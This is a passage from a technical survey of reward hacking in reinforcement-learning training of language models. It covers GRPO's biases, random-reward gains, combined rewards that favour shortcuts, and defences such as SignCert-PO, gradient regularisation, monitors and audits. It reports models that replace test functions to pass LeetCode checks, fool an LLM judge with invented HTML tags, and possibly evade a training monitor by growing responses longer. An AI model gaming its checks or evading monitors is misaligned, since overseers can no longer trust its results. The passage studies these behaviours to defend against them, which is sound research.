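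- Policy training and evaluation. A rising reward may not bring better evaluation results. Lambert and Calandra think this link contributes least to the problem, but it is the easiest to check, by plotting the two against each other.

One of their examples is the Llama 2 chat model, which refused to explain how to kill a Linux process because it confused stopping a program with killing a living creature. They suggest that reward models overvalue phrases such as safety warnings, and that the policy learns to exploit this. This is a position paper with no experiments of its own, but the curves of true reward against KL divergence in the previous section show the kind of mismatch it describes.

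Lambert and Calandra recommend changing one stage while holding the others fixed to find out which link is causing the problem. Their advice also applies to the learning algorithm, which can optimise something other than the reward even when the reward is exactly what the designers want.

### What GRPO increases with pass-or-fail rewards

Suppose a response earns 1 if it passes a test and 0 if it fails, and let $p$ be the policy's probability of passing on a given prompt. The expected reward is then $p$. The average REINFORCE update is its gradient,

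$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - b)\,\nabla \log \pi\big] = \nabla p,$$

because the average of $\nabla \log \pi$ is zero and the baseline $b$ therefore drops out. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which in a large group is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Its average update is

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2 \arcsin \sqrt p\,\big).$$

So over a set of prompts, REINFORCE optimises the average of $p$, while GRPO optimises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. Davis and Recht (2025) derive this result in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* They also show that rejection sampling, in which the model imitates only its passing responses, optimises approximately the average of $\log p$.

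The weight $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is 10.05 at $p = 0.01$ and 2 at $p = 0.5$. An extra percentage point of passes therefore counts five times as much on the harder prompt. Real groups are small, however, and a group without a single pass contributes nothing. The formula that Davis and Recht give for finite groups limits the weight on the hardest prompts to $\sqrt{G-1}$, or 3.87 for a group of 16:

| Probability of passing | REINFORCE | GRPO, very large groups | GRPO, groups of 16 |
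|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 31.6 | 3.9 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 3.7 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

With groups of 16, the harder prompt counts about 1.9 times as much as the one with a pass rate of 0.5, not five times. Prompts that the model nearly always passes get the same extra weight, because the formula is symmetric in $p$ and $1-p$.

The weight is the same for exploits and honest solutions on the same prompt, so a rare exploit benefits only on prompts where few responses pass. On a very hard prompt, most of the responses that pass may be exploits.

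If the model is flexible enough to pass every prompt, all of these objectives have the same maximum, where every response passes. Davis and Recht compare choosing between GRPO and REINFORCE to choosing between two standard loss functions in classification, and they see no reason to prefer any rescaling of $p$ over $p$ itself. The choice of objective matters when training stops early or when progress on one prompt reduces progress on another.

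Suppose a model passes one prompt 1 percent of the time and another 50 percent of the time, and a change to the model would move these rates to 5 and 44 percent. The average pass rate would fall from 25.5 to 24.5 percent, which lowers REINFORCE's objective. But the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, where $p$ is a prompt's pass rate, would rise from 0.89 to 0.95, and GRPO's objective for groups of 16 would also rise. If the new passes are exploits and the lost ones were honest, GRPO would increase exploitation while lowering the proxy reward.

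A large weight doesn't guarantee a large update, because $\nabla p$ is small when passes are rare. If a single logit controls whether the model passes, the REINFORCE update is proportional to $p(1-p)$ and the GRPO update to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. At $p = 0.01$, the REINFORCE update is 25 times smaller than at $p = 0.5$, while the GRPO update is only 5 times smaller. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) applies both expressions to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, using Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on each problem as $p$. Problems of extreme difficulty supplied 13.9 percent of the training signal without division by the standard deviation and 24.7 percent with it. With groups of eight responses per prompt, 44 percent of the prompts gave GRPO no signal.

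### Overconfident predictions

A biased update is easiest to recognise when the reward has no flaw. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probability of yes-or-no outcomes that are partly random. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. A model maximises its average reward by stating the true probability. For an event that happens 80 percent of the time, a prediction of 80 percent gets −0.50 on average, and a prediction of 99 percent gets −0.93.

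Their first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own rate of "yes" answers, and a minimal model that chose a prediction between 1 and 99 percent for each category. GRPO ended up predicting 99 percent whenever the true rate was above one half and 1 percent whenever it was below. In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted whether disturbing one gene would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity, and real laboratory data supplied the outcomes. The table gives the calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies:

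| Algorithm | Artificial questions | Gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

Removing the division alone fixed the problem. Very different clipping limits gave nearly the same results on the artificial questions, so clipping was not responsible. All four algorithms were about equally accurate when the researchers counted any prediction above 50 percent as a "yes", so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the difference.

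Bereket and Leskovec trace the bias to the spread of rewards, which depends on the outcome. A simplified version of their argument shows why GRPO's predictions go all the way to the extremes. Suppose an event has probability $p$ and the model's predictions cluster around $\hat p$. If the event happens, raising the prediction slightly changes the reward at a rate of $1/\hat p$. If it doesn't, the rate is $-1/(1-\hat p)$. The average push on the prediction is

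$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \frac{1-p}{1-\hat p},$$

which is zero when $\hat p = p$. But every response in a group faces the same outcome, so the spread of the group's rewards is proportional to $1/\hat p$ in one case and $1/(1-\hat p)$ in the other. Dividing by the spread cancels both rates and leaves

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1.$$

This is positive for any event that is more likely than not, whatever the current prediction, so the prediction rises until it reaches the upper limit.

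The overconfident model earns less reward than a calibrated model would, so it isn't exploiting its reward. No change in the designers' aim or the scoring rule explains why training made it overconfident.

### Longer wrong answers

GRPO's standard loss also divides each response's contribution by its length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this makes length matter even if the reward ignores it. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.58, but one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000. Each token contributes −0.0058 in the short answer and −0.00058 in the long one, so the model is penalised less per token for the long answer. Among correct answers, the bias favours short ones, because each of their tokens is reinforced more strongly.

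DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on examples, and the model's responses grew longer during training. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that the length bias may explain part of this growth, which many people took as a sign that the model was learning to reason. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, drops the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. It kept wrong answers from growing steadily longer while maintaining reasoning performance. A model with 7 billion parameters trained this way scored 43.3 percent on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

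They also found the division by length in several popular open-source versions of PPO, although PPO's published objective doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless. So two developers who both say they used PPO may have optimised different objectives.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives some independent support for the idea that long wrong answers get too small a penalty. It compares two methods of fine-tuning a model on its own sampled responses, one using only correct responses and the other using both correct and incorrect ones. The second method produced longer outputs, as one would expect if the penalty were too small.

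When a model trained with a learned reward model becomes long-winded, the reward model may give higher scores to long answers, the algorithm's update may be biased, or both. If the reward is instead a pass-or-fail test on the final answer, the reward is unlikely to be the cause, because extra length doesn't increase the reward unless it helps the model find the answer.

### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

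The proof that RLOO's gradient estimate is unbiased requires each response to be independent of the rewards given to the others in its group. Rewards for diversity break this condition because a response that repeats another lowers the reward of both.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, work out what the update increases in this case. For each response, it follows the gradient of

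$$\text{the response's own reward} + \alpha \times \text{its effect on the rewards of the others}.$$

The true gradient of the group's average reward has $\alpha = 1$. REINFORCE with a baseline from outside the group has $\alpha = 0$. RLOO and GRPO without division by the standard deviation have $\alpha = -1/(K-1)$ for a group of $K$, so they train each response to do better than the others, partly by lowering the others' rewards.

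A survey question shows the effect. Suppose that 60 percent of a country's adults would answer "yes" and 40 percent "no", and the designers want the model to give the two answers in those proportions. Let $t(y)$ be the share of people who give answer $y$. The reward is $2t(y)$ minus the fraction of the other responses in the group that give the same answer, and the group's average reward is highest when the model matches the population. With two responses per group, the difference between their rewards is

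$$r_1 - r_2 = 2t(y_1) - 2t(y_2),$$

because the penalty for repeating an answer applies to both and cancels. Only the popularity of the answers is left, so training leads to a model that always says "yes". According to the formulas of Gao, Shi and colleagues, training on this question would settle at these rates:

| Method | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 100% |
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 80% |
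| GRPO, groups of 8 | 73% |
| REINFORCE | 70% |
| True gradient | 60% |

The researchers tested the prediction by training Qwen3.5-9B for 200 steps on survey questions from many countries. Before training, the squared distance between the model's answers and people's answers on unseen questions was 0.197. GRPO with groups of two raised it to 0.491, and REINFORCE lowered it to 0.131. With groups of four or eight, GRPO lowered it to about 0.18. An estimator they corrected to have $\alpha = 1$ lowered it to between 0.07 and 0.08 at every group size.

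A second experiment used open-ended prompts and a reward that multiplied quality by diversity. With groups of two responses, GRPO reduced the number of distinct answers among ten samples from 4.33 to 2.65. Responses became less varied as the weight of the diversity reward increased. For simple diversity bonuses, a larger weight can correct the bias if groups have more than two responses. With groups of four, the right multiplier is 3. No multiplier works for groups of two, and none fully corrects a reward that multiplies quality by diversity.

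Darling uses a reward of this last kind, but its experiments used groups of eight. In a small example that Gao, Shi and colleagues solved exactly, GRPO with groups of eight reached 96 percent of the best value for such a reward, so the bias may have had little effect on Darling's results.

Whether it is a fault for an algorithm to optimise something other than the group's average reward depends on what the designers intended. Pref-GRPO, for example, rewards each image by its win rate against the others in its group. The average win rate is always one half, so no policy can raise it and its gradient is zero. Training still improves the images because the update favours the winners.

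### The random-reward puzzle

If the reward is a coin flip, every policy has the same expected reward, so the true gradient is zero. Yet Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4 percent. Rewards for matching wrong answers added 24.1 points, rewards for putting the answer in a box added 13.8, and rewards for correct answers added 29.1. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse with random rewards.

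Part of the gain came from a habit the model already had. In 65 percent of its responses, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code and then made up the output, since it could not run the code. It got 60.9 percent of those answers right, compared with 28 percent of the others. Training on random rewards raised the share of responses with code to as much as 95.6 percent. If accuracy had stayed the same within each type of response, this shift would account for about 10 of the 21 points. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training.

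The reward here could not have favoured any behaviour, but a developer who saw fake program output become more frequent during training might conclude that it favoured fake output.

### Does clipping explain the gains?

Shao and colleagues propose that clipping makes likely behaviour more likely. Under random rewards, upward and downward pushes on a token balance on average unless clipping removes more of one than the other. With the usual limit of 20 percent, a token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the upper limit, which would be a probability of 1.08. It can fall below the lower limit of 0.72, after which clipping removes further downward pushes. It therefore loses some downward pushes but no upward ones, whereas a token with a probability of 0.01 can reach both limits. When Shao and colleagues prevented clipping in three ways, they did not see the same rise in code use and accuracy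 within 650 steps, although other runs without clipping went up or down by chance. They left the mechanism open in the first version of their paper, but give clipping as the explanation in the abstract of their February 2026 revision.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared algorithms by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards. Performance stayed flat under RLOO and under REBEL, a method that approximates the natural gradient, but changed greatly under PPO and GRPO. GRPO improved the model with one random seed and made it worse with another. To rule out causes specific to language models, they also built a problem with two actions that were equally good on average. GRPO drifted towards whichever action was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE did not.

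GRPO's division by the standard deviation can't produce this drift by itself when rewards are random. A response's average advantage is still zero after the division, because positive and negative values are equally likely. Clipping is therefore the most likely cause in the two-action problem. But a bias towards likely actions doesn't explain why one language-model run got worse. Even with an unbiased method, noise in the gradient can move the policy during a single run when the average gradient is zero.

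Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the clipping explanation. When they repeated the training with and without clipping, accuracy often rose without it and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens. They also calculated that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

The calculation is less decisive than the experiments because it compares average sizes and ignores direction. The unclipped part averages to zero under random rewards, so its total over $n$ independent rollouts grows with $\sqrt n$, while a consistent bias grows with $n$. If the whole correction pointed one way, a bias one seventeenth as large as the noise would match it after about 300 rollouts, fewer than the roughly 2,000 in each training step.

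Chen and colleagues think that the strength of the model matters more. A distilled Llama model, which had learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, went from 65.6 to 76.6 percent in 100 steps of random-reward training without clipping, before its gradients exploded at around step 150. A smaller Qwen2.5-Math model didn't improve in the same way. They argue that random rewards do less damage when most of the model's responses are already correct. In a group of $G$ with $n_c$ correct responses, the total advantage of the correct ones falls short of what accurate rewards would give by an average of

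$$\frac{n_c\,(G - n_c)}{G}.$$

But accurate rewards would give exactly this total, so random rewards remove the whole signal on average, however strong the model is. The argument can explain why strong models fluctuate less, but not why they improve.

A third explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems during earlier training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, describes a test that gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The results of Shao and colleagues also support this explanation, since rewards other than the correct one changed accuracy by only −0.4 to +4.5 points on AIME problems from 2025, which are newer than the models.

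The distilled Llama's gains suggest that the effect isn't limited to Qwen. But they don't rule out contamination, because Chen and colleagues acknowledge signs of it in both the original Llama model and the distilled model's teacher. The smaller Qwen model may also be contaminated but didn't improve much, so contamination alone is probably not enough to produce large gains.

Clipping could cause the shift towards likely responses, and contamination and the Python habit could explain why that shift raises the score. According to the review, the cause of the higher score is an open question, partly because the experiments used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

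If clipping does favour likely behaviour, it makes rare exploits slightly harder to learn and common ones slightly easier. But when an exploit is the only way to pass a hard prompt, GRPO's extra weight on hard prompts makes that exploit easier to learn. It is not known which effect is larger in practice.

### Flawed reward or biased update?

When training produces bad behaviour, a developer can first check whether the reward favours it, without any further training. The developer compares the average proxy reward, including any KL penalty, of the misbehaving policy with that of a better-behaved one, such as an earlier version of the model. If the misbehaving policy scores higher, as the circling boat in CoastRunners does, the reward favours the behaviour. If it scores lower, as the overconfident forecasters and the collapsed agents in the Dark Room experiments did, the reward doesn't explain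 why training ended there. A lower score doesn't prove that the update is biased, though, because an unbiased algorithm can also get stuck or stop too early.

A stronger test is to repeat the training with an unbiased estimator, keeping the reward, prompts and starting model the same. If each response's reward doesn't depend on the other responses in its group, this means using RLOO's advantages, dividing the loss by a constant instead of each response's length, and taking one gradient step per batch so that clipping never applies. If the reward does depend on the group, RLOO is also biased, and the test requires an estimator such as the corrected one from Gao, Shi and colleagues.

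The two versions take steps of different sizes, so the developer should run several seeds of each and compare them at equal proxy reward, not after equal numbers of steps. If the bad behaviour returns as the proxy reward rises, the reward is probably the cause. If the proxy reward rises just as high without the bad behaviour, the original update is more likely the cause. If the proxy reward doesn't rise, the test is inconclusive, and the learning rate may be too low. Restoring the original settings one at a time shows which matter. Bereket and Leskovec isolated the effect of dividing by the standard deviation this way.

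As another control, a developer can replace every score with a coin flip and look for behaviour that becomes more common across many seeds. Any consistent change must come from the update, since the rewards don't depend on what the agent does. But this test would miss the bias behind the overconfident predictions, because that bias arises from how normalisation changes an informative reward.

A flawed reward and a biased estimator can both contribute to the same exploit. On hard prompts, the exploit may earn the most reward while GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards gives those prompts extra weight. An unbiased estimator would then reduce or delay the exploitation, but the exploit would still earn the most reward. An unbiased update can even follow a flawed reward more closely, which may be one reason RLOO had a higher hack rate than GRPO on Yao and colleagues' refusal reward.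 An exploit that appears under RLOO but not under GRPO is therefore still a reason to repair the reward.

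## Can a change of algorithm prevent exploitation?

When an exploit earns the most proxy reward, maximising the proxy means using the exploit. A different algorithm can avoid it only by stopping before it reaches the maximum, by converging on a policy that doesn't maximise the proxy, or by learning something about the true reward.

### An easy reward added to a hard one

Developers often add a bonus, for short answers say, to a reward for correct ones. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li and colleagues show that two sensible rewards can add up to a flawed one. Their model has one prompt and three actions. Each action can earn a primary reward (for a correct answer) and an auxiliary reward (for a short one), with these probabilities:

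| Rewards earned | Do nothing | Shortcut | Honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | $\eta$ | $\eta$ |
| Primary only | 0 | 0 | $(1-\eta)\rho$ |
| Auxiliary only | 0 | $1-\eta$ | 0 |
| Neither | 1 | 0 | $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$ |

Here $\eta$ is the chance that one response satisfies both rewards, and $\rho$ is the chance that an honest attempt is correct when it doesn't. A function $f(\text{primary}, \text{auxiliary})$ combines the two rewards into one number. If $f$ treats them alike, as a plain sum does, the shortcut's average reward exceeds the honest attempt's by

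$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big(f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big).$$

In the example, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$. With a plain sum, the shortcut scores 0.09 higher than the honest attempt (1.10 versus 1.01), even though the shortcut is correct only 10 percent of the time and the honest attempt 91 percent.

Li and colleagues prove that GRPO ends up always taking the shortcut, whatever the starting probabilities, as long as none of them is zero. The theorem assumes that:

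- $f$ is symmetric, pays more for one reward than for neither, and never pays less for both than for one;
- $\eta$ and $\rho$ are below 1, and groups have at least two rollouts;
- each action has its own logit, and every update equals its average, so there is no sampling noise;
- there is no clipping and no KL penalty.

In one calculation, honest attempts are initially nine times as common as the shortcut. GRPO first makes them even more common, but then the shortcut becomes dominant.

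The proof also covers Dr. GRPO and the exact policy gradient. MO-GRPO, which normalises each reward separately before adding the advantages, also ends at the shortcut in this example, but the proof doesn't cover it. When $\eta$ is high enough, MO-GRPO can settle on either action, depending on where it starts.

The theorem gives the destination and not the travel time. With $\eta = 0.8$ and $\rho = 0.5$, one calculation needs a million updates before the shortcut's probability reaches 99 percent. Real models got there much sooner. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems, with a bonus either for responses under 200 tokens or for negative final answers, which are correct about 5 percent of the time. They measured pass@4, the share of test problems that the model solves at least once in four attempts:

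| Training | pass@4, brevity bonus | Average length in tokens | pass@4, negative-answer bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, GRPO | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 |
| Both rewards, GRPO | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 |
| Both rewards, Dr. GRPO | 0.212 | 9 | 0.039 |
| Both rewards, MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 |
| Gated reward, GRPO | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 |

Switching algorithms made almost no difference. Changing how the rewards combine recovered most of the loss with a brevity bonus and nearly all of it with the other one. The gated reward, which they call trust-anchored gating, is

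$$R_P\,\frac{1 + \lambda R_A}{1 + \lambda},$$

where $R_P$ is the primary reward and $R_A$ the auxiliary one. With $\lambda = 1$, as in the experiments, a wrong answer earns nothing however short it is, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct answer earns 1. In the three-action model, the honest attempt now leads by 0.405. Under the same idealised updates, GRPO then ends at the honest attempt from any start, provided $\rho$ is above zero.

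Giving the bonus a smaller weight is a less reliable fix, partly because GRPO can cancel the weight. With weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on the bonus, the honest attempt has the higher average reward whenever $\rho$ exceeds 1/9. But in a group without a correct answer, GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes the effect of the weight, as it did with the small prediction reward in the Dark Room experiments. With these weights and the negative-answer bonus, Qwen3-4B kept a pass@4 of 0.616, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model fell to 0.040. Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, would preserve the weights, but the main experiments didn't test it on the weighted reward.

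Gating requires knowing which reward to trust. Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps and chose the reward that had moved the model least, measured by KL divergence per token. This method picked correctness every time. But gating can't repair a correctness check that is itself exploitable. In the LeetCode environment, for example, a response that replaces the test function would pass the gate.

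### Testing whether an advantage keeps its sign

The theorem does not rule out a better optimiser, because training is finite and a learned reward model is more reliable for some responses than for others. An algorithm that can identify unreliable scores could learn from the rest, even when nobody can fix the reward model.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose such a method, called SignCert-PO. They start from the usual design of a reward model, in which a neural network turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers $h$, called features, and a final layer computes the score $w^\top h + b$. The Dr. GRPO advantage of response $j$ is then

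$$A_j = w^\top (h_j - \bar h),$$

where $\bar h$ is the average of the features over the group. Now suppose that the final layer's weights are slightly wrong, and that better weights lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $w$. Switching to them could change $A_j$ by at most $\varepsilon \lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert$. The smallest change in the weights that could flip the advantage's sign is therefore

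$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}.$$

If an advantage's sign is flipped, the update makes a bad response more probable. SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by $1 - \varepsilon/\Delta_j$, which gives that advantage's worst value over all weights within the allowed distance.

For example, two responses that each have an advantage of 1, at distances of 2 and 10 from the average features, have $\Delta_j$ of 0.5 and 0.1. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, their advantages become +0.6 and −1, so the update discourages the more unusual response. The method sets $\varepsilon$ for each batch so that a chosen share of responses has $\Delta_j$ below it. If that share is 40 percent, the method deliberately introduces an objective mismatch by pushing 40 percent of responses in the opposite direction to the one implied by the reward model.

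Ono and colleagues tested it using either a larger reward model or GPT-4.1 nano as the true reward. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won against human-written reference responses. The last column shows the best of three other methods designed to resist exploitation.

| Task and base model | Before RL | Dr. GRPO | SignCert-PO | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 60.0 | 47.0 |
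| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 66.0 | 78.3 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 72.0 | 69.1 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 91.2 | 90.0 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 48.6 | 38.3 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 50.8 | 48.6 |

On the instruction-following task, Dr. GRPO made both models worse than before reinforcement learning, and SignCert-PO made them better. The gain was largest for the smallest model and shrank when the proxy was trained on more preference data. Slower training alone doesn't seem to explain the gain. With Pythia 1B, the true reward at the end of the SignCert-PO run was higher than at any point in the Dr. GRPO run, so stopping Dr. GRPO early would not have matched it.

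SignCert-PO's protection failed at a KL weight of 0.001, where true reward collapsed as it did under Dr. GRPO. Ono and colleagues also used the true reward to choose every method's settings, which a developer who has only the proxy can't do.

The formula for $\Delta_j$ suggests that the test has a more basic limit, because it can detect a fragile score but not one that is wrong without being fragile. Since $A_j = w^\top(h_j - \bar h)$, the size of a response's lead cancels, and $\Delta_j$ depends only on the angle between $h_j - \bar h$ and $w$. An exploit that changes the features in exactly the direction that $w$ rewards therefore gets the largest possible $\Delta_j$. In practice, responses with a larger $\Delta_j$ still had the same advantage sign under the true reward more often.

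### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) suggests that exploits tend to sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change to the policy loses much of the reward. Suppose that similar responses have similar true rewards. If the proxy gives two similar responses very different scores, at least one score must be wrong. A policy on a sharp peak produces such pairs much more often than a policy on a broad plateau.

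They prove a version of this for policies that choose from a continuous range of actions with Gaussian noise. If a share $P$ of sampled pairs are close together but differ by more than $K$ in proxy reward, and their true rewards can differ by at most $D$, then the proxy's prediction loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

$$2\,\big(S(K) - S(D)\big)^2 P,$$

where $S$ is the logistic function. The bound is weak. With $K = 2$, $D = 0.5$ and $P = 0.1$, it guarantees an excess loss of only 0.013, while a reward model that guesses at random has a loss of 0.69. Language models don't meet the assumptions either, since their responses are discrete, and changing one digit can turn a right answer into a wrong one. So the case for the method rests on experiments.

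The method, gradient regularisation, subtracts a penalty on the squared length of the gradient:

$$J(\theta) - \gamma\, \lVert \nabla J(\theta) \rVert^2.$$

To estimate the penalty's effect, the algorithm computes the gradient $g$, takes a small trial step along it and computes the gradient $g_+$ there. If the trial step has size $\epsilon$, the parameters then move in the direction

$$g - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\frac{g_+ - g}{\epsilon}.$$

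The correction holds the policy back where the gradient is growing, as on the way up a steep peak. It adds little computing time because both gradients are computed from the same responses. In one set-up, it added about 0.09 seconds to a step in which generating text took 7.4 seconds.

The penalty does not remove the exploit from the top of the objective, because the gradient is zero at a maximum and so is the penalty. But it can block the way there. Return to the three-response example, and suppose that wrong answers have disappeared and the exploit has probability $p$. In terms of the logits, the penalised objective is

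$$\frac{1+p}{2} - \frac{\gamma}{2}\, p^2 (1-p)^2.$$

With $\gamma = 10$, the penalised objective rises until $p$ is about 0.06, falls until about 0.40 and then rises to its highest value at $p = 1$. An exploit that starts at 0.1 percent of responses therefore gets stuck near 6 percent, whereas one that starts at 50 percent takes over. The same penalty lets honest attempts replace wrong answers only because honest attempts start at nearly half of all responses. If they had started at 1 percent, they would have got stuck too. At least in this example, gradient regularisation keeps rare behaviour from replacing common behaviour, whether or not the rare behaviour is an exploit.

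The most striking results come from training Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with a small language model as the judge. The judge saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5, but the policy learned to fool it with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. These are the accuracies on test problems, in percent:

| Training | 0.5B model | 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 |
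| Judge, no regularisation | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| Judge, KL penalty | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Judge, gradient regularisation | 41.0 | 67.8 |
| Rule-based check, no regularisation | 52.1 | 72.9 |
| Rule-based check, gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 |

Gradient regularisation prevented a run from failing. Replacing the judge with a rule-based check of the answer helped even more, without changing the algorithm. On the instruction-following task, where the reward was a learned model and the main alternative was a KL penalty, gradient regularisation scored 1.6 points higher for both smaller models and 6.4 points higher for the 3-billion-parameter model.

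Ackermann and colleagues also tested whether the path training takes matters, apart from the optimum it aims for. Reference resets keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. If training reached the optimum between resets, each round would multiply a response's probability by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$, so $i$ rounds would end at the same policy as one round with a weight of $\beta/i$. In theory, then, resets only weaken the penalty. But with Pythia 1B on summaries, resets raised the win rate from 62.2 to 78.1 percent, and no fixed weight matched them. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to flatter regions that the policy reaches late in each round, where the proxy was also more accurate. Resets did not help Qwen2.5 1.5B, which had a win rate of 82.0 percent with them and 82.5 percent without.

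They warn that the method may favour flat exploits, though they saw none. LeetCode seems a likely place to find one. The exploit there could well be flatter than an honest solution, because almost any solution passes once a response has replaced the test function, whereas a single wrong character can make an honest solution fail.

### What the proxy can't reveal

Suppose the third response in the three-response example is an unusually good solution with a true reward of 1 instead of an exploit. An algorithm whose only inputs are the responses, their starting probabilities and their proxy rewards must behave the same way in both cases, because none of these have changed. If it stays with honest attempts, it avoids the exploit in the original case but misses half of the attainable true reward in the new one.

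SignCert-PO and gradient regularisation avoid this problem only by assuming that wrong scores, unlike right ones, are either fragile or sharply peaked. When that assumption fails, the algorithm needs evidence about the true reward.

### Penalise flagged exploits or drop them?

One source of such evidence is a monitor, a program that flags suspected exploits during training. The team that built the LeetCode environment compared two ways of using a monitor. One was a penalty that took away the 3 points for passing the tests, which left a flagged response with the 0.5 points that most failures get. The other was screening, which removed flagged responses from the update.

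With a perfect monitor, the penalty and screening both nearly eliminated exploitation. The final hack rate was about zero with the penalty and 0.9 percent with screening, and both models solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. Some exploitation remained with screening because it doesn't discourage related behaviour, such as replacing the test function in a correct solution.

Less accurate monitors widened the difference. Across all monitors, four screening runs and one penalty run ended with hack rates above 20 percent. But the penalty also punished honest solutions that the monitor flagged by mistake. At equal monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more of the problems.

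Overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether a monitor would work. The team flipped some of one monitor's verdicts to make it 90 percent accurate, and the model learned to exploit in one of its three penalty runs. A classifier that read the model's internal activations was only 80 percent accurate during training, yet the hack rate in its penalty runs was zero. A language-model judge was right about half the time but caught 85 to 95 percent of exploits. It still gave protection when used for a penalty, but the model learned the exploit in two of its three screening runs.

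A simple calculation shows how a penalty can fail. If the monitor catches 90 percent of exploits, the average exploit earns

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8,$$

which is still more than the 0.5 for a failed attempt. If the monitor catches a share $c$ of exploits, the penalty must exceed $3/c$ points to make exploiting worse than failing on average. That is 3.3 points at 90 percent and 6 points at 50 percent. Screening fails in another way. When the monitor removes most of a batch, the few exploits it missed make up a large part of what remains.

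The policy may also learn to get past the monitor. In runs that ended in exploitation, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during training. In one of them, responses grew to more than 1,000 tokens, a length at which the judge made more mistakes. There were too few runs to establish that the policy was evading the monitor, but the risk exists because a monitor that affects the reward is part of the proxy, so training can reward the policy for exploiting the monitor's mistakes.

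### Where to spend a limited number of checks

Sometimes a reliable check exists but is too resource-intensive to run on every response. *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, by Li and colleagues (a different team from the one behind *Multi-Reward Hacking*), studies how to run such a check, which it calls an audit, on only a fraction of the responses that pass less intensive tests. The developer has to decide which responses to audit and what reward to give when an audit catches an exploit.

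Their rule audits whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passing responses, where GRPO reinforces an exploit most strongly. In a group of 16 where every passing response is an exploit, auditing removes 6.7 times as much reinforcement per check when there is one exploit as when there are 12. Early in LeetCode training, audits under this rule also found exploits more often, in 55 to 63 percent of cases, compared with 44 to 46 percent when the groups came in random order.

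A caught exploit then gets the reflected penalty. If $a$ is the reward for passing and $b$ the reward for failing, a caught exploit receives

$$2b - a,$$

which is as far below $b$ as $a$ is above it. In LeetCode $a = 3.5$ and $b = 0.5$, so the penalty brings the reward to −2.5. Consider a group where all the passing responses are exploits and the audit catches them all. Every reward $r$ becomes $2b - r$, since failures stay at $b$. The mean becomes $2b - \bar r$, and the advantages become

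$$(2b - r_i) - (2b - \bar r) = -(r_i - \bar r).$$

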